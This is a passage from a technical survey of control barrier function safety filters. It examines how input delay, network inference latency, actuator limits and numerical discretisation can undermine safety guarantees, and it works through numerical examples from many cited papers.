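The predictor in that comparison was given the leading vehicle's braking for the next half second, which radio messages between the vehicles could supply. Molnar, Alan and colleagues then tested a predictor without this information, which assumed that the leading vehicle's acceleration would stay constant. They also gave the truck an additional lag of 0.25 s that the model left out. Both control laws now included a term that makes them input-to-state safe, so that errors enlarge the safe set by a limited amount.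 The law without a predictor, which in effect treats the whole delay as a disturbance, used large inputs and still violated the limit slightly. The law with the approximate predictor stayed safe with much smaller inputs. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

### Unmodelled delay and limits on the command

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) drops the requirement that the designer know the delay. The filter uses a linear discrete-time model to predict the state ℓ steps ahead, assuming the new input stays constant over those steps, and applies the discrete-time barrier condition to the predicted state. The idea is that if ℓ exceeds the delay, the input has had time to affect h.

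They tried this on a double integrator with a one-step delay that the filter's model left out. The constraints held with ℓ = 3 and failed with ℓ = 1. They also simulated a bicopter, a two-rotor craft that must tilt before it can move sideways. The filter ran every 5 ms, and its model ignored the tilting, which acts like a delay. Looking 40 ms ahead was not enough, but looking 100 ms ahead horizontally and 400 ms ahead vertically kept the craft within its position and speed limits.

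The method is simple and keeps the filter convex, but its theory covers a system that holds each input for ℓ steps. The actual filter chooses a new input at every step, and Paredes Salazar and colleagues stress that the two systems are not equivalent. The prediction also leaves out inputs that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. The main evidence for the method therefore comes from simulations, and a designer who does not know the delay cannot be sure that ℓ exceeds it.

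*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) handles an uncertain delay and a limited input together. The command u becomes part of the state, and the filter corrects its rate of change. The limit on the command then becomes a second barrier function, h_u = u_max² − u², alongside the one for distance. The program checks both barriers at the predicted state.

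In one cruise-control simulation, a car drives at 20 m/s behind another at 14 m/s, its braking is limited to 1.96 m/s², and it responds after a delay of 1.2 s. Without a predictor, the safety filter broke both the distance limit and the braking limit. With an exact predictor, the acceleration matched the delay-free case but came 1.2 s later, and both limits held. When the predictor assumed a delay of 0.6 s, the car violated the distance limit. Adding a robust term, which grows as the state nears the safety boundary, made the filter brake earlier, and both limits held again.

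Their theorem keeps the original safe set invariant if the prediction error changes the controller's output by less than a tunable amount, and a larger set invariant otherwise. Multiplying the prediction error by the Lipschitz constants of the nominal controller and the filter converts it into an output error. If the nominal controller is a neural network, its Lipschitz constant is therefore needed again, though sampling margins had made it unnecessary. The two barriers can also conflict. Kiss and colleagues derive an exact condition for when the program has a solution, and the robust terms can make an otherwise solvable program unsolvable.

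### The time a network takes

The delays in these examples come mostly from engines and motors, but learned policies add their own. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) such as π0 typically need tens to hundreds of milliseconds per inference, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) describes the delay as worst for diffusion and flow-matching models, which refine an action over several passes. Predicting a chunk of actions spreads the computation across them, but the first action still has to wait for the network to encode the images and finish those passes, as *RAVEL* (2026) notes.

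Many systems now use asynchronous inference, in which the robot carries out the rest of the old chunk while the network computes the next one. The robot then waits only if the network takes longer than the chunk lasts. At 50 actions per second, a chunk of five actions lasts 100 ms. Longer chunks avoid the wait, but *When to Switch* (2026) warns that their later actions become unreliable without new observations.

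Asynchronous inference lets the robot keep moving while the network computes, but the observation is just as old when the new actions start. If the robot switches to each new chunk on arrival, its motion jumps at the boundary and task performance suffers. Several remedies amount to predictor feedback for the network. VLASH uses the actions already under way to predict the robot's state when the new chunk starts, and gives the network that state as input, but the images are still out of date. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a trained module that predicts the observations as well as the robot's state.

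*Acting While Understanding* (2026) divides the network instead. A module that interprets images and language runs in the background, and an action module plans a new chunk at every control step from the robot's current state. The network runs on a server, and communication with the robot typically adds 10 to 15 ms, which the reported inference speeds leave out. A designer who took τ from those speeds would underestimate it by that much.

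The barrier theorem does not depend on where the proposed input comes from. The guarantee therefore holds even for an action based on an image 580 ms old, as in the example from Gao and colleagues, if a filter below the network checks the action against a fresh measurement. A torque-level filter like that of Morton and colleagues can run at more than 1 kHz on joint readings, and the τ in its proof is the delay of that loop alone. The network's latency then reduces performance, because stale proposals need more correction.

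This separation fails when the filter needs a large network. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that takes its constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". It uses the image and language encoder of π0.5, a successor of π0, and a small network that estimates how safe an action is. In its fast mode, the filter replaces an unsafe action with the output of a learned safety policy. In its other mode, it scores 200 candidate actions and picks the safe one closest to the proposed action.

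Tabbara and colleagues timed both modes against a limit of 50 ms, since the simulated robot arm runs at 20 Hz. The fast mode takes about 43 ms, including 42 ms for the encoder. The candidate search takes about 220 ms, more than four times the limit. They used the search in their main experiments, but the simulator waited for it to finish, so the delay did not affect the simulated arm.

| Task, with camera images | Measure | No filter | Fast mode (43 ms) | Candidate search (220 ms) |
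|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a block and carry it to a goal | Collisions | 76% | 44% | 46% |
| Grasp a block and carry it to a goal | Success | 100% | 46% | 40% |
| Stack three blocks in a given order | Success | 0% | 33% | 52% |

The search is better than the fast mode mainly at completing the stacking tasks, and the two are about equally safe. Given these results, the fast mode is the sensible choice for a real arm. Neither mode guarantees safety, and collisions remained common in both.

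A command computed within the 50 ms control period is still delayed. If it is ready after 43 ms and used for 50 ms, it is based on an observation between 43 and 93 ms old. In the grasping task, commands can move the arm up to 5 cm per step, or 1 m/s, while the filter's safety distance is 2 cm. At that speed the arm would cover the safety distance before the first corrected command arrived. If the search ran back to back on a real arm, its commands would be based on observations between 220 and 440 ms old. The tests used a scripted controller that needs less than half a millisecond, and a learned policy in its place would have to share the same 50 ms.

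Prediction can recover part of this loss. A predictor can estimate the arm's current state from joint readings and the commands already sent. Those don't determine how other things in the scene move, so the filter needs a margin for them like the one for the braking car. If a person's hand may move at 1 m/s in any direction, the filter has to keep an extra 9 cm from it in the fast mode and an extra 44 cm with the search.

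## Whether the actuators can deliver the input the proof assumes

A filter that acts on fresh measurements can still fail if the brakes or motors are too weak to carry out its command. With unlimited input, any h whose L_g h is never zero is a CBF, because a large enough u always satisfies the inequality. If the input is bounded, the system can be in a state that is currently safe but from which no available input can keep it safe.

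Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, give the minimal example x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and the safe set x ≤ 2. At x = 2, an input of −2 would hold the state still, but the strongest available input, −1, leaves it moving outward at 1 per second. From x = 1.5, the state reaches 2 within 0.7 s whatever the controller does. The controller can keep the state in the safe set only if it starts at x ≤ 1.

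### Braking in front of a wall

Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at distance d and speed v, with maximum braking deceleration a. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, point out two faults in the obvious barrier function, h = d. It has relative degree two, and its safe set contains states from which the vehicle cannot stop before the wall, such as 1 m away at 12 m/s.

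The exponential CBF handles the relative degree but not the actuator limits. On the boundary of its permitted set, where v = p₁d, it requires a deceleration of p₁v. With p₁ = 0.5 per second, the required deceleration at 12 m/s is 6 m/s², and brakes limited to 4 m/s² can satisfy the condition on that boundary only up to 8 m/s.

Subtracting the stopping distance, as in Prebet and Platzer's car model, gives a barrier that respects the limit:

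h = d − v²/(2a).

If u is the vehicle's acceleration towards the wall, then h' = −v(1 + u/a), and the barrier condition with α(h) = γh becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At h = 0 this requires u ≤ −a, which is full braking. The filter never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, for any γ.

The braking deceleration a is an assumption about the tyres and the road. Suppose the designer used 4 m/s² and the vehicle achieves only 3 m/s² on a wet surface. At 12 m/s the filter may not brake until the wall is 18 m away, but stopping now takes 24 m, so the vehicle hits the wall at 6 m/s. If braking starts on the boundary at any speed v, the impact speed is v√(1 − 3/4), which is half of v.

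### Magnitude limits, rate limits and lag

A brake may be too weak, but its force may also build up at a limited rate or lag behind the command. The table shows how each of these limits affects the stopping distance from 12 m/s, which is 18 m if the vehicle can decelerate at 4 m/s² immediately.

| Limit | Example | Assumption it breaks | Extra stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3 m/s² instead of 4 | The required input is available | 6 m |
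| Rate | Braking builds up by 8 m/s² per second | The required input is available at once | 3.0 m |
| Lag | Braking approaches the command with a time constant of 0.25 s | The model is exact | 2.9 m |

Under a rate limit, the available inputs depend on the previous one, so the state x no longer contains all the information the filter needs. Under a lag, the force on the vehicle differs from the command u in the model. This raises the relative degree by one, because the command directly affects only the force's rate of change. At this speed, a lag uses up about as much distance as a pure delay of the same length.

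Electricity grids have the same problems. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) designs filters for inverters, which connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. After a loss of generation, the inverters must inject enough power to keep the frequency within limits. The ideal filter assumes that every inverter can deliver whatever power the filter computes, and it needs data from the whole network. The practical version uses local measurements and approaches the ideal correction with a lag set by a time constant. The paper bounds the gap between the two. A shorter time constant shrinks the part caused by the lag but not the part caused by measurement errors. The paper analyses the effect of limited power separately.

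### Removing the unrecoverable states in advance

An input-constrained barrier shrinks the safe set until the limited input suffices. Agrawal and Panagou define

b₁(x) = the minimum over admissible u of [h'(x, u) + α₀(h(x))].

Because b₁ is a minimum over the admissible inputs, it describes the worst one. Where b₁ ≥ 0 and h = 0, no admissible input can make h fall, so the state cannot leave the safe set there. The controller then only has to keep b₁ nonnegative. If the inputs are too weak for that as well, the designer repeats the step to get b₂ from b₁, and so on up to some b_N. The remaining set contains the states where h and all the b's are nonnegative. The theorem requires that at each of these states some admissible input satisfies the barrier condition for b_N. Any Lipschitz controller that satisfies this condition keeps the remaining set invariant.

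For x' = x + u with α₀(h) = kh, the first step gives

b₁ = (2k − 1) − (k + 1)x.

With k = 2, the condition b₁ ≥ 0 becomes x ≤ 1, the largest set that any controller can protect. With k = 1 it becomes x ≤ 0.5, which is valid but smaller. With k = 5 it becomes x ≤ 1.5, and the construction fails because the input cannot hold the state there. The method does not specify k, so the designer has to choose functions and check the result.

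Agrawal and Panagou studied the headway rule h = D − 1.8v with braking limited to 0.25 g, or 2.45 m/s². At h = 0 the rule requires braking at the closing speed divided by 1.8, so the car can obey it only if it closes at less than 4.4 m/s. They shrank the safe set in two steps, then searched numerically for the remaining state where the best available input meets the safety condition by the smallest margin. The smallest margin they found was 2.33, well above zero, but the problem is not convex, so a solver can miss a worse state.

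In simulation, an ordinary filter with its output clipped to the input limit began to brake at 5.0 s, reached the limit at 5.9 s and left the safe set. The input-constrained filter began to brake at 2.9 s and stayed safe. Its online program is as small as the ordinary filter's, since the extra work is in deriving b₂. The theorem assumes continuous updates and an exact model.

### Adding the input to the state

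*Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (Ames, Notomista and colleagues, 2020) introduced the integral barriers that Kiss and colleagues later combined with a predictor. The command u is part of the state and obeys u' = φ(x, u) + w, where φ steers it towards the proposed input and w is the filter's correction. The filter enforces h_u = u_max² − u², the barrier for the input limit, and h_e = h' + α(h), which depends on x and u. Both conditions are linear in w, so the filter remains a QP. A limit on w is a rate limit, and the same extended model can include equations for a lagging actuator. *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety* (2023) similarly places control dynamics between the filter and the machine.

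The theorem keeps both the state and the input within their limits if the QP has a solution. That condition carries most of the difficulty, because adding u to the state does not make the brakes stronger. Kiss and colleagues state their exact test for this as follows. Write the two conditions as b_e·w ≥ a_e and b_u·w ≥ a_u. If each can be met alone, they conflict only where the vectors b_e and b_u point in exactly opposite directions, and there a solution exists if and only if

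a_e‖b_u‖ + a_u‖b_e‖ ≤ 0.

For a single input, this means that the lower bound on w must not exceed the upper bound.

In a cruise-control simulation by Ames and colleagues, a car with a target speed of 24 m/s approached another car travelling at 14 m/s. Imposing both barriers kept the headway and the wheel force within their limits. The theorem assumes continuous time, so a program that updates u in steps can break even the input limit. When u = 0, h_u' = −2uw is zero for every w, so the barrier does not bound the rate w. With 20 ms updates, any rate above 50 u_max per second then takes u past its limit in one step. A cap on w prevents this.

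### Simulating the recovery manoeuvre

The stopping distance in h = d − v²/(2a) summarises a manoeuvre, which is to brake fully until the vehicle stands still. For most machines no such formula exists, but a program can simulate the manoeuvre, as the racing drone's filter did. The designer supplies a backup controller π that respects the input limits and a small set S₀ that π keeps invariant, such as all standstill states. Let φ(s, x) be the state reached after following π for s seconds from x, and let T_b be the length of the simulation. The backup barrier is

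h_b(x) = the smaller of min h(φ(s, x)) over 0 ≤ s ≤ T_b, and h₀(φ(T_b, x)),

where h₀ is nonnegative exactly on S₀. So h_b ≥ 0 means that the manoeuvre stays safe throughout and ends in S₀.

Chen and colleagues impose the barrier condition on every point of the simulated manoeuvre. Each condition is linear in u, because the program also computes how a small change in the current state shifts each later point. They prove that the QP always has a solution when h_b ≥ 0, because a machine that applies π now carries out the simulated manoeuvre, so the predicted values of h do not change and the conditions hold. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this as feasibility inherited from the backup controller. For a broad class of systems, the method also reduces the relative degree to one except at isolated states.

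The proof covers every point of the manoeuvre, but a program checks finitely many. A vehicle braking from 12 m/s covers up to 1.2 m between checks spaced 0.1 s apart. If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, requiring h to be 0.6 m larger at each check also covers the points in between, because each lies within 0.6 m of a checked point. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) states its result in this sampled form, with the backup trajectory inside the set at separate instants. The simulation also relies on the model, so a backup that assumes 4 m/s² of braking on a road that allows only 3 m/s² fails just as the formula does.

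The size of the protected set depends on the backup manoeuvre. In a lane-keeping problem with three state variables, Chen and colleagues compared the sets protected by two backups with a close approximation of the largest set that any controller can protect. A backup that kept driving at a target speed protected a noticeably smaller set, whereas one that stopped the car and steered harder protected almost all of the largest set. Computing the largest set took 37 s in advance and is infeasible beyond four or five state variables. The backup filter also ran on a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, where each update took about 5 ms for the simulation and 28 ms for the QP. This limits the update rate to about 30 Hz, and the longer hold between updates offsets part of the method's advantage in handling actuator limits.

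Later work addresses both the computation that backup filters require and the difficulty of designing them. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) derives a closed-form backup filter, and *SAFTER* combines its checks of a stopping manoeuvre into one constraint. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) describes finding a valid pair of backup controller and set as the main challenge, and proposes a way to construct such pairs for vehicles.

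### Barriers trained under input limits

In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) train a network to represent h. A critic searches for states where the barrier condition requires more input than the actuators can deliver, and a learner adjusts the network to eliminate those counterexamples. They tested the method on a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables and four inputs, and the filter kept the system safe in nearly 100% of trials.

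This is a good result for a system too large for the older methods, but it comes from testing, and a search that finds no more counterexamples does not prove that none exist. More recent work also trains the backup controller. RLBUS (2025), which *SAFTER* reviews, learns a backup policy that enlarges the set of recoverable states. There is a good argument for using a network here, because the filter simulates the learned manoeuvre before relying on it. A poor backup network therefore mostly shrinks the protected set, whereas a poor learned h can certify a state from which no recovery exists.

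### Slack variables

The relaxation that keeps a filter's program solvable is a slack variable δ ≥ 0. The program becomes

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² + pδ² subject to L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) − δ and the input limits.

Some δ always makes this solvable, and a large p keeps δ small.

The car doing 22 m/s behind one doing 10 m/s has to brake at 6.7 m/s² when h = 0. If it can brake at only 2.45 m/s², and γ is 1 per second, δ stays positive for more than 5 s. During that time h falls to −11.7, so the gap is 11.7 m shorter than the rule requires. The car does not crash, because the gap never drops below 10 m, but it might have if the boundary had been a wall. A log of δ shows when the guarantee lapsed and for how long, which a low average over the whole drive can hide.

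The slack that Liu, Xiao and Belta added to their sampling margin is safer because it relaxes only the decay rate. Agrawal and Panagou used the same kind of slack in a simulation where a spacecraft with limited thrust successfully approached a rotating target from 100 m to 3 m inside a 10-degree cone. This slack does not help at the boundary, where h = 0 and γh is therefore zero for any γ.

### What a sampling margin costs in control authority

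The theorem of Breeden and colleagues requires spare control authority at the boundary, which the braking barrier may not have. If the brakes can deliver at most 4 m/s² and the designer uses a = 4, full braking at h = 0 gives h' = 0. Any positive controller margin then makes the program infeasible there, however fast the controller runs.

Designing for braking at 3 m/s² when the brakes can deliver 4 leaves some room, but it increases the stopping distance at 12 m/s from 18 m to 24 m. Full braking at h = 0 now raises h at the rate v/3. If the vehicle can also accelerate at up to 3 m/s², then η = 3(1 + 3/3) = 6 and the second-derivative margin ½Tη is 3T. The program therefore has a solution at the boundary only if v ≥ 9T. With 20 ms updates it fails below 0.18 m/s, which hardly matters, but the threshold rises to 0.9 m/s at 100 ms and 4.5 m/s at 500 ms. These failures come from the margin,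 since the vehicle can still stop by braking fully. A filter that switches to full braking when its program fails would stay safe, but one that repeats its last command might not.

An unstable system with bounded input may not recover from the small excursions outside the safe set that the argument for fast rates accepts. That argument relies on the filter pushing the state back. For x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, if a hold carries the state from 1 to 1.01, no allowed input can bring it back, and even under the strongest input it reaches 2 after 4.6 s. If the designer protects the smaller set x ≤ 0.5, the filter has input to spare at the boundary and can reverse an excursion of 0.01. Practical safety with a bounded input thus depends on protecting a set smaller than the recoverable one.

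### A balancing robot with almost no torque to spare

Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, measures how much room is left at each instant. A simulated two-wheeled balancing robot must stay within 8 cm of its starting point and tilt by at most 0.25 rad while being pushed. The robot is underactuated, meaning it has fewer inputs than directions of motion. A single wheel torque governs both position and tilt, and a torque that rights the body also rolls the robot away.

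When torque is the only input, each barrier condition sets a lower or an upper bound on it. These bounds and the motor's limit leave an interval of allowed torques, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposed torque. A program called a disturbance observer uses the robot's motion to estimate the push, with a bound on the estimate's error. The barrier conditions allow for that error and for errors in the model.

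When the push rose to 12 N and the motor was limited to 1.18 N·m, the interval of allowed torques almost closed. At 1.286 s in the worst run, the tilt constraint required at least 1.172733 N·m, which left an interval 0.007267 N·m wide, or 0.6% of the motor's limit. The proposed torque was 0.767 N·m. If the filter had known the true push and model error, the interval would have been 0.054 N·m wide, so the allowance for uncertainty removed most of that width.

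Fikri ran each test with all 16 combinations of 0.35% errors in four model coefficients. The table gives the number of runs that stayed safe and solvable for the full 8 s.

| Filter | Pushes of 10 N, limit 3 N·m | Push up to 12 N, limit 1.18 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound on the push | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier disturbance-observer method | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier uncertainty-estimation method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
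| Relaxed decay rate | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Fikri's filter, linear model | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Fikri's filter, nonlinear model | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The filter with the relaxed decay rate failed in every run, and changing its penalty from 10 to 1,000 did not help. The comparison uses Fikri's own adaptations of the other methods to one robot, so it does not rank the methods in general. The last row is more informative because the nonlinear equations differ only slightly from the linear ones at these angles, yet the difference closed the interval in half the runs. Fikri's theorem gives an exact test for whether a safe torque exists now and guarantees safety for as long as one does, but it does not guarantee that one will exist later.

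The guarantee also excludes the effects of sampling. In the tilt condition, 0.007267 N·m corresponds to a controller margin of 0.44 rad/s². The second-derivative margin η has to cover full torque in the wrong direction, which together with the push would accelerate the tilt at about 130 rad/s². With Fikri's gain of 8 per second, η is roughly 1,000 rad/s³, so ½Tη stays below 0.44 only if the sampling period T is under about 0.9 ms. This bound is pessimistic, because the filter would never apply that torque, and the linear simulation stayed safe with steps of 1 ms. But a proof for this robot at 50 Hz, where T is 20 ms, would need a less pessimistic margin, a stronger motor or a larger permitted tilt.

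## Whether a proof about a numerical model covers the physical system

Fikri's balancing robot stayed safe in a simulation with steps of 1 ms, and much of the evidence about learned controllers also comes from simulation. A simulator approximates the equations of motion with a rule that takes the state at one instant and returns an estimate of the state a short time Δt later. If an engineer verifies a certificate or trains a network on that rule, the result holds for the rule, and someone still has to show that it holds for the machine.

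### Local and accumulated error

An explicit Euler step follows the rate of change at its start in a straight line, and the true state curves away from that line. If x'' never exceeds M in size, one step is off by at most ½MΔt², the local error. A run of length t takes t/Δt steps, and each local error can grow as the motion continues. If nearby states separate at a rate of at most K, the accumulated error is at most

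(MΔt/2K)(e^(Kt) − 1).

Halving the step halves this integration drift. For an unstable system, though, the exponential makes the bound useless after a short while.

Runge-Kutta methods that evaluate the rate more times per step are more accurate. The midpoint method takes a trial half-step and uses the rate there for the full step, which makes the accumulated error proportional to Δt². The common fourth-order method uses four evaluations and has an error proportional to Δt⁴. The table shows what four methods compute for one second of motion with 10 ms steps. One system is x' = x, started at 1, and the other is a frictionless swing oscillating at 10 radians per second, started with amplitude 1.

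| Method | x' = x after 1 s | Amplitude of the swing after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 2.71828 | 1 |
| Explicit Euler | 2.705 | 1.64 |
| Implicit Euler (uses the rate at the end of the step) | 2.732 | 0.61 |
| Midpoint | 2.71824 | 1.001 |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 2.71828 | 1.000 |

Explicit Euler errs on the unsafe side when it underestimates how fast the unstable system runs away, and on the safe side when it exaggerates the swing. Implicit Euler overestimates the first and understates the second, so it would show a robot joint settling down when the real joint keeps swinging. A designer therefore cannot pick a method that errs on the safe side for every machine.

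### What a certificate for the stepped model proves

Suppose a verifier confirms the discrete-time barrier condition h(F(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every state, where F is one Euler step with the controller included. This proves that the sequence of Euler points never leaves the safe set. The physical state at the next update can differ from the Euler point by the local error e, so h can be lower at the physical state by as much as K_h e, where K_h is the Lipschitz constant of h.

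*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) contains this result for simplified models of a system. A barrier proved on the simplified model satisfies, on the true system, only

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h − K_h e.

Over many steps, this allows h to sink to −K_h e/γ. Suppose h is the distance to a wall, accelerations reach up to 5 m/s², and the decay rate is 1 per second, so that γ = Δt. With 50 ms steps, the local error is 6 mm and h may sink to −12.5 cm. With 10 ms steps, h may sink to −2.5 cm. The verifier can prevent this by requiring an extra margin of K_h e at every state. If h is a neural network, that margin can be much larger than necessary, because K_h is the network's steepest slope anywhere and the slope at the boundary may be far smaller.

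Continuous-time and discrete-time certificates also satisfy different conditions, and neither implies the other. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates and a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks them. Its continuous-time condition requires h to increase only on the boundary, while its discrete-time condition applies to every safe state. Suppose a point circles the edge of the unit disk at 1 radian per second while drifting inward at 1% of its radius per second. It satisfies the continuous condition, but its Euler model leaves the disk for any step longer than 20 ms. That false alarm does no harm to the machine. The more worrying error is a model that is safe when the machine is not.

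### A controller that works only on its Euler model

Nešić, Teel and Kokotović published the classic example in 1999, and Nešić and Teel (2004), in *A framework for stabilization of nonlinear sampled-data systems*, use it to open their analysis. The system is a triple integrator, in which the input is the rate of change of acceleration:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = x₃, x₃' = u.

Its Euler model over one sampling period T is

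x₁(next) = x₁ + Tx₂, x₂(next) = x₂ + Tx₃, x₃(next) = x₃ + Tu.

The controller

u = −x₁/T³ − 3x₂/T² − 3x₃/T

brings this model to zero in three steps from any starting state. The table shows both systems from rest at a position of 1 m.

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the Euler model (m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position of the real system (m) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.41 | 1.65 | −4.07 | 10.9 |

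These numbers are the same for every T. To see why, write y₁ = x₁, y₂ = Tx₂ and y₃ = T²x₃. The exact motion over one hold, with the controller inserted, becomes

y₁(next) = (5/6)y₁ + ½y₂
y₂(next) = −½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)
y₃(next) = −y₁ − 3y₂ − 2y₃,

and T has dropped out. One eigenvalue of this map is about −2.64, so one pattern of position, speed and acceleration changes sign and grows 2.64-fold at every update. A faster processor makes the same divergence happen sooner.

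The cause is the size of the input. Over one hold, the input moves the position by T³u/6, which the Euler model omits because it looks negligible for small T. But the controller's first term is −x₁/T³, so this term's omitted contribution is −x₁/6, a sixth of the position whatever T is. With T = 10 ms and a position error of 1 m, the controller commands a jerk of a million metres per second cubed.

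A controller can also fail by correcting too weakly. Nešić and Teel take x' = x + u with a model that treats the input exactly and approximates the drift x with Euler's method. At each update, their controller multiplies the model's state by 1 − ½T² and the real state by e^T − T − ½T², which exceeds 1 for every T. At T = 0.1 s the two factors are 0.995 and 1.00017. A verifier working on the model would certify the safe set |x| ≤ 1 and find that the state halves every 14 seconds. If the real state starts on the boundary, it leaves the set at the next update, but it takes almost seven minutes to double, so a short test could easily miss the growth.

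### When a design on an approximate model carries over

Nešić and Teel's positive result has three conditions, which must hold over the states where the machine operates.

1. A Lyapunov function V shows that the controller works on the approximate model, and it does so uniformly. V lies between two fixed functions of the distance to the target, it falls by at least T times a fixed function of that distance at every step, and its slope does not grow as the model becomes finer.
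2. The inputs stay below a bound that does not depend on T.
3. The model's error over one step shrinks faster than T.

If the sampling period T is small enough, a controller proven to stabilize the numerical model also brings the real sampled system close to the target, and as close as one likes for shorter T. The real next state lies within Tρ(T) of the model's, where ρ(T) goes to zero with T, so the Lyapunov function V is at most MTρ(T) higher than the model predicts, where M is its Lipschitz constant. Once Mρ(T) is less than half the guaranteed decrease per unit of time, V still falls on the real system, at least half as fast. Very near the target, the guaranteed decrease is so small that the error can outweigh it, so the argument doesn't prove convergence to the target itself. *On the stability of nonlinear sampled-data systems and their continuous-time limits* (2022) proves full convergence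 in some cases where earlier theorems gave only convergence to a region around the target.

The triple integrator violates the bound on the inputs, and the gentle controller fails because V falls by only about T² per step, no more than the model's error. All three conditions are needed in some form. *Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations* (Nešić, Teel and Kokotović, 2000) gives the example of a double integrator under u = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/T. Its Euler model converges at a rate that does not depend on T, but the real system has an eigenvalue of −1 and oscillates forever. Because the input contains 1/T, the one-step error shrinks only in proportion to T.

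Taylor and colleagues' theorem for barrier functions on approximate one-step models rests on similar assumptions. Neither theorem gives a value for T.

Approximate models can still be useful. Nešić and colleagues compared three controllers for x' = x³ + u, with the input held constant between updates, and used simulation to estimate the range of starting states from which the system returns to zero.

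| Sampling period | Continuous-time design | Euler-based design | Second-order design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | ±8.2 | ±19.1 | ±21 |
| 0.1 s | ±2.5 | ±5.1 | ±5.8 |
| 1 s | ±0.55 | ±1.0 | ±1.5 |

The approximate models at least account for the hold, and the better model's advantage is largest at the slowest rate. The comparison used only one textbook design for the continuous-time controller, so the factor of two may not generalize.

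### Neural certificates and simulator training

A neural certificate is a network trained to serve as h or V, usually alongside a neural controller. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train both kinds for groups of robots and platoons of vehicles. V certifies that each agent reaches its goal, and h that it avoids collisions. A network verifier searches for states that break the conditions, and training continues on the counterexamples. The verifier works on a one-step Euler model, so Zhou and colleagues add an error term to the condition to cover discretisation and errors in the dynamics, as the argument above requires. The invariance theorem behind this condition still assumes a controller that reacts at every instant, so an input held between samples needs its own margin.

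Methods that use no model still rely on data recorded at discrete times. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains certificates on a finite number of recorded trajectories. The certificate needs a bound on h' at every instant, but two neighbouring records give only the average of h' between them. The paper shows that if h' changes at a rate of at most M, its lowest value over an interval of length Δt is at most ½MΔt below the average. A certificate that meets its condition on the records with a margin of ½MΔt therefore also meets it between them. The method avoids integration drift because the trajectories come from the system itself. So far it certifies systems with a given behaviour and does not design the controller.

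Reinforcement learning in a simulator with a fixed step is also design on an approximate model, although the designer never writes the model down. The bound for CBF-RL, for instance, applies to Euler steps. Clipping the network's actions meets the theorem's requirement of bounded inputs. The one-step error shrinks fast enough with the step size while the motion is smooth, but it may not when a foot strikes the floor. A trained policy does not come with the uniform Lyapunov or barrier function that the theorem requires. The theorem also concerns a family of controllers, one for each step size, whereas a trained policy is a single controller with a fixed step size.

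Nešić and Teel treat the sampling period and the integration step as separate quantities, which suggests a simple partial check. An engineer can keep the control period fixed, rerun the trained policy with the integration step cut to a half and a quarter, and compare the lowest value of h in each run. If that value keeps falling, the simulator's integration drift was keeping h higher than it should have been. If it settles, integration drift is probably not the problem, though the simulator's equations may still be wrong.

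### A planner whose theorem stops at the integrator

Coker and Cui (2026) are unusually explicit about this limit in *Exact-Safe MPPI*. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples many candidate input sequences, simulates each one, and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better on the control objective. Coker and Cui run a barrier QP inside every simulated path and again on the chosen input.

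Coker and Cui are mainly concerned with several obstacles at once. An earlier planner merges the barriers into one smooth function, with ρ setting its sharpness. Where two barriers are equal, this function lies below the true minimum by ln 2/ρ, which can make a safe passage look closed in the middle of a narrow gap. Coker and Cui instead impose the barrier condition separately for every obstacle whose h is close to the smallest. For a vehicle whose input is its acceleration, they calculated the sharpness below which the merged barrier closes the gap. None of the 1,050 runs with a merged barrier below that threshold got through. The calculation is in continuous time and the runs used Euler steps, so here the continuous-time prediction held after discretisation.

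The safety theorem guarantees that the state stays in the certified set if the motion follows the differential equation exactly. Coker and Cui write that the theorem "does not directly extend to its Euler discretization". Their planner takes one coarse Euler step per planning step, while execution uses finer steps and reruns the filter at each one. Large steps can carry a numerical trajectory out of the set. Shortening the execution steps reduced these errors, and with 2 ms steps no executed trajectory left the set.

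The planner's coarse steps matter less than they seem to, because a bad prediction degrades performance but the filter still corrects the input before it is applied. The 2 ms finding is harder to transfer to a physical system, because the executed motion was also simulated and the filter ran at every simulation step. The result therefore describes a filter running at 500 Hz on a perfect model. Coker and Cui leave guarantees for sampled-data implementations to future work.

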